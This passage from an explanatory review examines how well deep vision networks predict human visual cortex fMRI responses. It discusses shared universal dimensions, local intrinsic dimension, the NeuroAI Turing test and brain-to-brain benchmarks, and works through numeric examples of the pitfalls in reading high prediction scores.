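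Language-model features predict higher visual cortex well, but this is weak evidence about the role of language in the brain. Caption training is one good option among several when choosing a backbone.

### Why unlike networks tie

If so many networks predict the brain about equally well, they may share the features that matter. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this by looking at each dimension of a network separately. They ran 872 NSD photographs through each network and split the activations of every layer into principal components. For each component they then computed two numbers:

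- Universality is how well other networks' activations predict the component. It is the median correlation over all the other networks in the set.
- Brain similarity is how well a person's fMRI responses predict the component, averaged over the eight NSD participants.

The brain similarity score reverses the usual direction of prediction and gives each component its own score. An encoding model can combine thousands of features to fit one voxel, which makes it hard to tell which features account for the fit.

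The researchers did this for three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of one network that started from different random weights, 19 architectures trained on the same task, and nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks. Together, the networks had about 229,000 components. Most were particular to one network, and brain responses predicted them poorly. A small group was common to nearly all the networks, and brain responses predicted these best. The rank correlation between a component's universality across networks and its similarity to the brain was 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the set. Almost no components that were rare among networks matched the brain well.

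Shared features would explain the ties between networks. Suppose every network has a feature for how much of the picture a living thing takes up, plus features that no other network has. If voxel responses depend mostly on the shared feature, all the networks will predict them equally well, however much they differ otherwise.

Part of the correlation arises because components with a lot of variance are easier to predict from anything, including other networks and brains. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 but remained significant. Untrained networks also share components, but brain responses predict these much less well than the components trained networks share.

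Chen and Bonner also report that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This measure depends mainly on the dimensions with the largest variation, so removing thousands of small ones may barely change it, though a voxel-wise encoding model could still need them. The method also kept only each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the image, which discards position. The result therefore concerns what is in a picture and is weak evidence about the fine spatial detail that V1 responds to. It is still uncertain what the shared dimensions capture. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) examines whether they reflect concepts such as object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours.

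### Local intrinsic dimension

Yu and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the shape of a network's representation. Each image is a point in the network's feature space, and they ask in how many directions the points around it spread out. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional even when it lies crumpled in a three-dimensional room, and in the same way a network with 1,000 features may place similar images on a surface with far fewer dimensions. To estimate the number, they:

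1. find the image's K nearest neighbours in feature space and measure their distances
2. divide the distance to the farthest of these neighbours by the distance to each of the others, and take the logarithm of each ratio
3. average the logarithms and take 1 divided by the result
4. average this over all images

For example, four neighbours along a line might lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms are then 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, which average 0.79, and the estimate is 1.3. On a flat surface, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so the four would lie at about 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2. The logarithms are half as large, so the estimate doubles to 2.5. Both estimates are too high because there are so few neighbours, but the second is correctly twice the first. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the neighbours lie at about the same distance, so the logarithms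 are very small and the estimate is large.

Yu and colleagues found that networks with a lower local dimension resembled one another more, classified ImageNet pictures better and predicted EBA better. Larger networks and larger training sets were both associated with a lower dimension, which would connect this account with the findings on scale. But dimension might be only a by-product, since training on more images could separately improve a network's score and lower its dimension.

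The evidence comes mainly from ConvNeXts. When the researchers added other architectures, the correlations weakened but stayed significant. The sample included only three ViTs, too few to show whether dimension predicts ViT scores.

The main text and the appendix also contradict each other on the direction of the effect. The main text reports a negative correlation between dimension and the score in EBA, so that simpler representations match the brain better. The appendix reports a significant positive correlation in EBA for each of the eight people. This could be a wording mistake, or it could come from the choice of K, because the appendix notes that correlations can change sign when K is large.

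The choice of K, the number of neighbours, is another problem. The central claim is that local structure, measured with few neighbours, matters more than global structure. Yet when Yu and colleagues pooled the architectures, they used 1,000 neighbours for the comparison with the brain and 50 for the other comparisons, because those values had worked best in their earlier results. Choosing K this way favours strong correlations, and 1,000 neighbours is hardly local. Until someone settles the sign and fixes K in advance, shared dimensions are the better-supported explanation of the ties.

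### Beyond everyday photographs

Most of these comparisons use photographs of everyday scenes, and networks that predict the brain equally well on those photographs may differ on other images. Suppose one network detects people by their shape and another by the colour of their skin. In photographs the two cues nearly always occur together, so both networks predict EBA well. A line drawing shows the shape but no skin colour. Downing and colleagues found that EBA responds to line drawings of bodies, so only the first network would still predict its response.

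The readout can fail on unusual images too. In the earlier ridge regression example, the fitted weights were 1.4 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 1. The error is small for an ordinary image, in which the two features are about equal. For an image with features of 3 and −3, the model predicts 3 but the true response is 0. Held-out photographs from the same collection would rarely expose this error.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI responses to real-world and artificial objects. The networks fully captured the responses of lower visual areas to real-world objects, but not those of higher areas. They did not fully capture the responses of either level to artificial objects. Changing the architecture or training, or adding feedback loops, made no difference. The networks are now old and none was a transformer,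 so the result is a reason to test current networks on artificial objects, but it doesn't settle how well they would do.

Even when all the images show objects, the choice of image set can affect whether a network appears to match the brain. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* used representational similarity to test networks on two such sets. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance that the networks accounted for.

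| Pictures and network | Early visual cortex | Rear of higher visual cortex | Front of higher visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-orientation set, trained without labels | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| Object-orientation set, trained on categories | 82 | 91 | 87 |
| Inanimate objects, trained without labels | 74 | 47 | 32 |
| Inanimate objects, trained on categories | 65 | 41 | 28 |

The two kinds of network score within ten points of each other everywhere, but changing the images lowers scores by up to 62 points. One would conclude from the first set of images alone that modelling higher visual cortex was nearly solved.

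The THINGS photographs, each centred on a single object, also give lower scores than NSD. But the gap that Gokce and colleagues found may come from the recordings. Participants saw each of the 8,640 THINGS training pictures only once, so the readout is fitted to noisier responses, and the ceiling doesn't correct for that. When the researchers extrapolated their curves to an unlimited number of training pictures, the score rose to 1.0 for THINGS but only to 0.8 for NSD. The exact limits are unreliable, but they suggest that the lower score for THINGS doesn't mean the networks handle object pictures worse.

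### Does EBA keep its place?

In Yu and colleagues' scores, models still predict EBA better than the place regions when the network changes. EBA's ranking is less certain when the images change, because the well-matched cluster near body-responsive cortex didn't stand out in the THINGS dataset. Gokce and colleagues give an average score for all of THINGS, which can't show where EBA ranks.

Using video could change the ranking again. Gokce and colleagues note that video networks can outperform still-image networks in areas that respond to motion, and EBA lies next to such an area.

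Doerig and colleagues also tested their caption-based model without pictures, by giving it new sentences about people and about places. It predicted higher responses to the sentences about people in EBA and the face areas, and to the sentences about places in PPA and OPA. The model has evidently learned what these regions prefer. But they didn't scan anyone reading the sentences or looking at matching pictures, so this only compares the model with what neuroscientists already knew.

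A stricter test would fit the readout weights to photographs and then use the same weights to predict responses to other kinds of pictures. Gokce and colleagues fit new weights for each dataset, and representational similarity has no fitted weights, so neither provides this test. The closest result is from Gu and colleagues, who used models fitted to NSD photographs to generate pictures that strongly activated EBA in new people. Those pictures were still limited to what the generator could produce.

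Downing and colleagues' pictures would suit this test well. A researcher could freeze an EBA model fitted to NSD and use it to predict responses to line drawings of bodies, stick figures, and the same stick figures with their parts rearranged. EBA responds differently to intact and rearranged stick figures, but a model that relies on skin, clothing or the usual surroundings of people would predict much the same response to both.

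## Judging what a high prediction score shows

A model of EBA could predict responses to photographs very well and still fail on stick figures. This matters because people often treat a high score as evidence that a network represents images as the brain does. Their argument has three steps:

1. A linear map from the network's features predicts a region's responses to new images well.
2. A linear map can only weight features and add them up, so the network must already contain the information that drives the region.
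3. The network and the region therefore represent images in the same way.

Steps 2 and 3 can both fail.

### Why unlike systems can score well

Step 3 fails because a network can contain the features a region responds to along with many others. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and each voxel in a region responds to one of the same ten. Ridge regression finds those ten and gives the other 990 almost no weight. The score is nearly perfect, although most of the layer has no counterpart in the region. Predicting the network from the region would reveal the mismatch. When Chen and Bonner did this with real networks, brain responses predicted most of the networks' components poorly.

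A single score also doesn't show which features a network lacks. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, demonstrates this with a simulation of 1,500 stimuli that vary in five independent properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. A simulated brain keeps all five, mixed together across 32 measurements. One network keeps only the two positions and another keeps only the other three properties, so they share none. Yet they predict the brain's responses with correlations of 0.55 and 0.71, and the brain predicts their features with correlations of 0.84 and 0.90. These scores make both networks look fairly brain-like, but don't show that they match different parts of the brain's code.

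Kamitani's alternative is to change one property of the image at a time and check whether the brain's and the network's responses change in corresponding ways. In real scans of five people, the changes matched most closely for the difference between living and non-living things. The error for that property was 39% of the error with shuffled data, compared with 52% for the next-best property.

Step 2 fails when features occur together in the photographs. Suppose a voxel responds only to people, and a network has a feature for things people use, such as chairs and bicycles, but none for people. Of 100 photographs, 40 show both, 40 show neither, 10 show only people and 10 show only the objects. The network's feature then correlates with the voxel's signal at 0.6 and explains 36 percent of its variance. Held-out photographs from the same collection would give the same result. The correlation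 would fall to zero with photographs in which people and the objects appeared independently.

Real networks with similar scores can rely on different parts of a picture. Luo and colleagues mapped the picture parts that raise each network's predictions. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 had similar scores, but CLIP's and SigLIP's maps resembled each other more than either resembled DINOv2's. In food-responsive cortex, DINOv2's map of a pizza left out the toppings, and in face areas its maps depended less on the eyes, nose and mouth. The method used to extract the maps probably doesn't explain this pattern, because the researchers used the same method for SigLIP and DINOv2 and a different one for CLIP. The comparison of 224 networks also supported the conclusion that networks with similar scores can differ.

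### Another person's brain as the yardstick

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a network should match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its behaviour can pass for a human's. To run the test, a researcher would:

1. choose a measure of similarity, such as linear prediction
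2. apply it to pairs of people, which gives a set of brain-to-brain scores
3. apply it to the network and each person, which gives a set of network-to-brain scores
4. compare the two sets with a statistical test

The network passes if the test shows no difference and its scores aren't systematically worse. Researchers can choose the measure, so a network can pass with one and fail with another. Feather and colleagues also require a model of a whole person to match people's behaviour.

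Passing the test means only that the researcher failed to find a difference, which is more likely with few people and noisy scans. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient. They propose collecting more data and checking whether the brain-to-brain score is still rising.

The noise ceiling depends on how consistently one person's responses repeat, and it limits every predictor. The brain-to-brain score, which measures how well one person's responses predict another's, is usually lower because people's brains differ and because the other person's scan is noisy too.

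Noise in the predicting person's scan can make a network seem to predict a voxel better than another person's brain does. Suppose a voxel in person B has a noise ceiling of 0.60 in variance units, and an equally noisy voxel in person A would account for 80 percent of its variance if neither scan had any noise. With noise in both scans, A's voxel would reach an r² of only about 0.29 (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60). A network, whose features contain no noise, reaches 0.35 and appears to be the better predictor, although it would account for only about 58 percent of the variance in B's voxel (0.35 / 0.60) if B's scan had no noise.

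| Predictor of B's voxel | Measured r² | Divided by B's noise ceiling | Also corrected for noise in the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's voxel | 0.29 | 48% | 80% |
| Network | 0.35 | 58% | 58% |

The network's measured score is higher than person A's, but its score is well below A's after the full correction. Feather and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the responses' reliability and the predictions' reliability. In practice, a researcher predicts B from many of A's voxels, whose noise partly averages out, so the problem is usually smaller than in this example.

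A network can also predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does. Each brain has peculiarities that don't help predict anyone else's, and a network trained on many varied images may come closer to the average brain. Feather and colleagues compare this to a crowd's average guess being better than most individual guesses.

### Forty-seven networks and ten people

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used existing 3-tesla scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. Each saw 1,000 clips three times for fitting and 102 clips ten times for testing. The analysis covered 19 regions from the Human Connectome Project's atlas, so it has no score for EBA itself.

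Twenty-six of the 47 networks were ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as estimating depth or removing noise, using the same four million indoor pictures. The other 21 included ResNets, ConvNeXts, CLIP, several video networks and VGGT, a transformer trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The still-image networks processed each video frame separately, and the researchers averaged the features over time. For each network and region, they chose the best layer on the training clips, then measured ridge regression's R² and representational similarity on the test clips.

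V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks that learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip, scored highest overall. VGGT and a CLIP network with a ResNet-50 design came close, although they differ from V-JEPA 2 in architecture, training task and training data. The 26 indoor networks scored lower than all the others. The scores therefore separate weak networks from strong ones much better than they separate the strong ones from each other.

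Höfling and colleagues compared these scores with two brain-to-brain references. The lower one predicts a person's brain responses from those of one other person at a time, and the higher one from the average of the other nine people's. The table gives the best network's R² in seven of the regions, divided by the lower reference.

| Region | Best network | Share of the one-person reference |
|---|---|---|
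| V1 | V-JEPA 2 (large) | 1.10 |
| V4 | V-JEPA 2 (large) | 0.92 |
| V3A, upper visual cortex | V-JEPA 2 (large) | 1.26 |
| LO1, outer side | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.33 |
| Fusiform face complex | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.02 |
| MT, motion area | V-JEPA 2 (giant) | 0.88 |
| FST, next to MT | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.79 |

In 13 of the 19 regions, the best network did at least as well as another person's brain, though it didn't necessarily predict those regions especially well. VGGT's R² was 0.35 in MT, 75 percent of the score from another person's brain, and 0.30 in LO1, 127 percent of that score, because one person's MT predicts another's much better than one person's LO1 does.

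Beating the lower reference is also a modest achievement, since a single person's scan is noisy. The nine-person average is substantially higher, and Höfling and colleagues suggest it may be the more meaningful target. With representational similarity, the top V-JEPA 2 network did not reach even the lower reference, scoring 57 percent of it in V1 and 86 percent in V6.

### How the tie rule works

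To decide which networks tie for first place, Höfling and colleagues resample the participants. A small invented example has three people and two networks:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Network B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Network A has the higher average. We draw three people at random, allowing repeats, and average A's scores for them. For instance, drawing person 1 twice and person 3 once gives 0.17, and drawing person 2 once and person 3 twice gives 0.27. After many draws, the middle 95 percent of these averages fall between 0.10 and 0.30. Network B's average of 0.17 is within that range, so we count B as tied with A.

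By this rule, several networks tied for first place in most of the 19 regions. But the rule can produce ties too easily because it doesn't account for both sets of scores coming from the same people. Network B is behind by 0.03 in every person. If two networks were equally good, the chance that one would beat the other in all ten real participants would be 1 in 512. Some of the reported ties may therefore be small but consistent differences.

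### Matching a region's relations to other regions

Höfling and colleagues add a second requirement, that a network layer resembling V1 should have an alignment pattern similar to V1's. This pattern is the list of scores for how well V1 in one person predicts each visual area in another person. V1 predicts V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and areas further forward less well still.

Here is an invented example with four regions. Each number is a prediction score divided by the brain-to-brain reference.

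| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Network C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Network D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.70 |

C and D predict V1 equally well, but only C matches V1's pattern of scores across regions. D predicts every region about equally well, so its layer contains V1's information without resembling V1 in particular. The pattern correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a network that predicted every region half as well as C would also get 0.93. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to tie for the best on both prediction score and pattern.

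The pattern is a fair standard only if it is stable between people. For each participant, the researchers averaged the patterns from all pairs of other participants and correlated this average with the participant's own patterns. The correlations ranged from 0.68 in V4 and V8 to 0.91 in V1 with representational similarity, and from 0.57 to 0.82 with linear prediction.

Höfling and colleagues also compared the patterns with a map of the brain's wiring, averaged over 1,065 people. The patterns matched the wiring better than chance in only six regions, including V1, V2 and V3. The comparison therefore gives independent support for the patterns in early visual cortex, but much less for those in higher areas.

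The V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest prediction scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly, so the second requirement eliminated them there. The requirement also sharply cut the number of tied networks in most regions. The networks that remained were the best of those tested, but no network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did.

Nonaka and colleagues had earlier also tested relations between regions, by measuring how closely the order of a network's layers follows the order of the visual areas. Comparing people with one another gave a score of 0.59, while AlexNet scored 0.42 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.14. Their score describes a whole network, unlike the pattern test, which compares one layer with one region.

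Failing the pattern test is weaker evidence against a network than it may appear. The brain's pattern comes from voxels, each of which averages over a huge number of neurons. In V1, this averaging may lose detail that would help predict higher areas. If so, an exact copy of V1's neurons could predict the face area better than V1's voxels do, and so fail the test. The test also uses the layer with the highest prediction score, but another layer of the same network might match the pattern better.

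### When prediction is enough

These problems matter less to someone who only needs good predictions. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a network that is a useful tool from one that models how visual cortex computes, and they accept that the usual scores may be enough to identify a good tool. Feather and colleagues give the example of brain-computer interfaces, where researchers can test an intervention on a simulated brain first. They add that a network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can inspect every step of its computation.

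A model used as a tool still has to work on the images and people it is meant for. The images designed to drive EBA did so when Gu and colleagues showed them to new people in a scanner. Two other studies used fitted models to find out what a region responds to, and both checked the results against existing scans.

Luo and colleagues' mapping method, BrainSAIL, takes weights fitted to a ViT's summary of the whole image and applies them to each patch. It first changes the last attention step so that each patch gets the same kind of vector as the summary. It then averages these vectors over 51 shifted or mirrored copies of the image to remove artifacts.

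They coloured the cortex by the model's weights, so that voxels with similar weights had similar colours. The colours lined up with the face, body and place regions that a separate localiser scan had found. They also compared each kind of region's maps with CLIP's own maps for the five categories, as they did for the body regions. Guessing among the five categories would be right 20 percent of the time.

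For place regions, "places" was the best match for 75 to 89 percent of the photographs, depending on the person. For face regions, "faces" was the best match for 40 to 54 percent. For word regions, "words" came first in only one of the four people, while food came first in two and bodies in one. Word regions may respond to food, as some earlier work suggests, or food and writing may simply appear together in many photographs.

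The scans confirmed where the regions are and which pictures drive them, but not that the highlighted part of a picture drives the response. To test that, researchers would have to scan people looking at the same pictures, once with the highlighted part covered and once with a different part covered.

*In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (Hwang, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) examines cortex outside the known visual regions. The researchers divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and fitted an attention readout on DINOv2 features for each of the four people who finished NSD. For each person, they kept the 175 to 196 parcels with the most reliable and predictable responses, most of which were outside the labelled visual areas. They then used the model to find the 32 ImageNet pictures with the highest predicted response in each parcel. They also ran a version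 of the search with pictures from an image generator guided by the model.

The parcel's label was the average CLIP vector of the 32 pictures. If the label is right, NSD test photographs closer to it should produce stronger measured responses in the parcel. The baseline label came from the 32 training photographs with the strongest measured responses, so choosing them required no model.

| Source of the label | Parcels labelled better than chance, all four people |
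|---|---|
| Strongest measured responses in the training scans | 604 of 744 |
| Model's choice from ImageNet | 586 of 744 |
| Pictures from the guided image generator | 600 of 744 |

Hwang and colleagues write that the model's labels generally beat the baseline, but these totals show no advantage. The rank correlations between closeness to the label and measured response were also roughly 0.15 for all three. The model did slightly better when the label for one person came from the other three people's data, with an average rank correlation of 0.094 against 0.086. These scans therefore support most of the labels but give little reason to prefer the model to the measured responses.

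The method's advantage is that it can suggest pictures unlike any the participants saw. In one parcel, the pictures with the highest predicted responses showed hands using tools for all four people, and other researchers have reported responses to tools in nearby cortex. Another parcel, in subject 2, seemed to respond most to zebras, but Hwang and colleagues suspect this is only because NSD contains so many pictures of zebras and giraffes. They haven't yet shown the chosen pictures to anyone in a scanner, so for now these preferences are hypotheses.

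### Questions for a claim that a model "sees like the brain"

- Which networks failed the same test? If a dozen very different networks pass, the test gives little reason to single out one of them.
- Is the comparison with one other person, with an average of several people or with the noise ceiling, and does it correct for noise in the other person's scan?
- Does the layer that predicts a region also predict regions that it shouldn't resemble?
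- Did the test pictures separate things that usually appear together, such as people and their surroundings?
- Did the researchers make predictions for new kinds of pictures and then scan people looking at them?
- Does the network also behave like a person, for example by confusing the same objects? "Sees" implies this, but a prediction score for voxels doesn't measure it.
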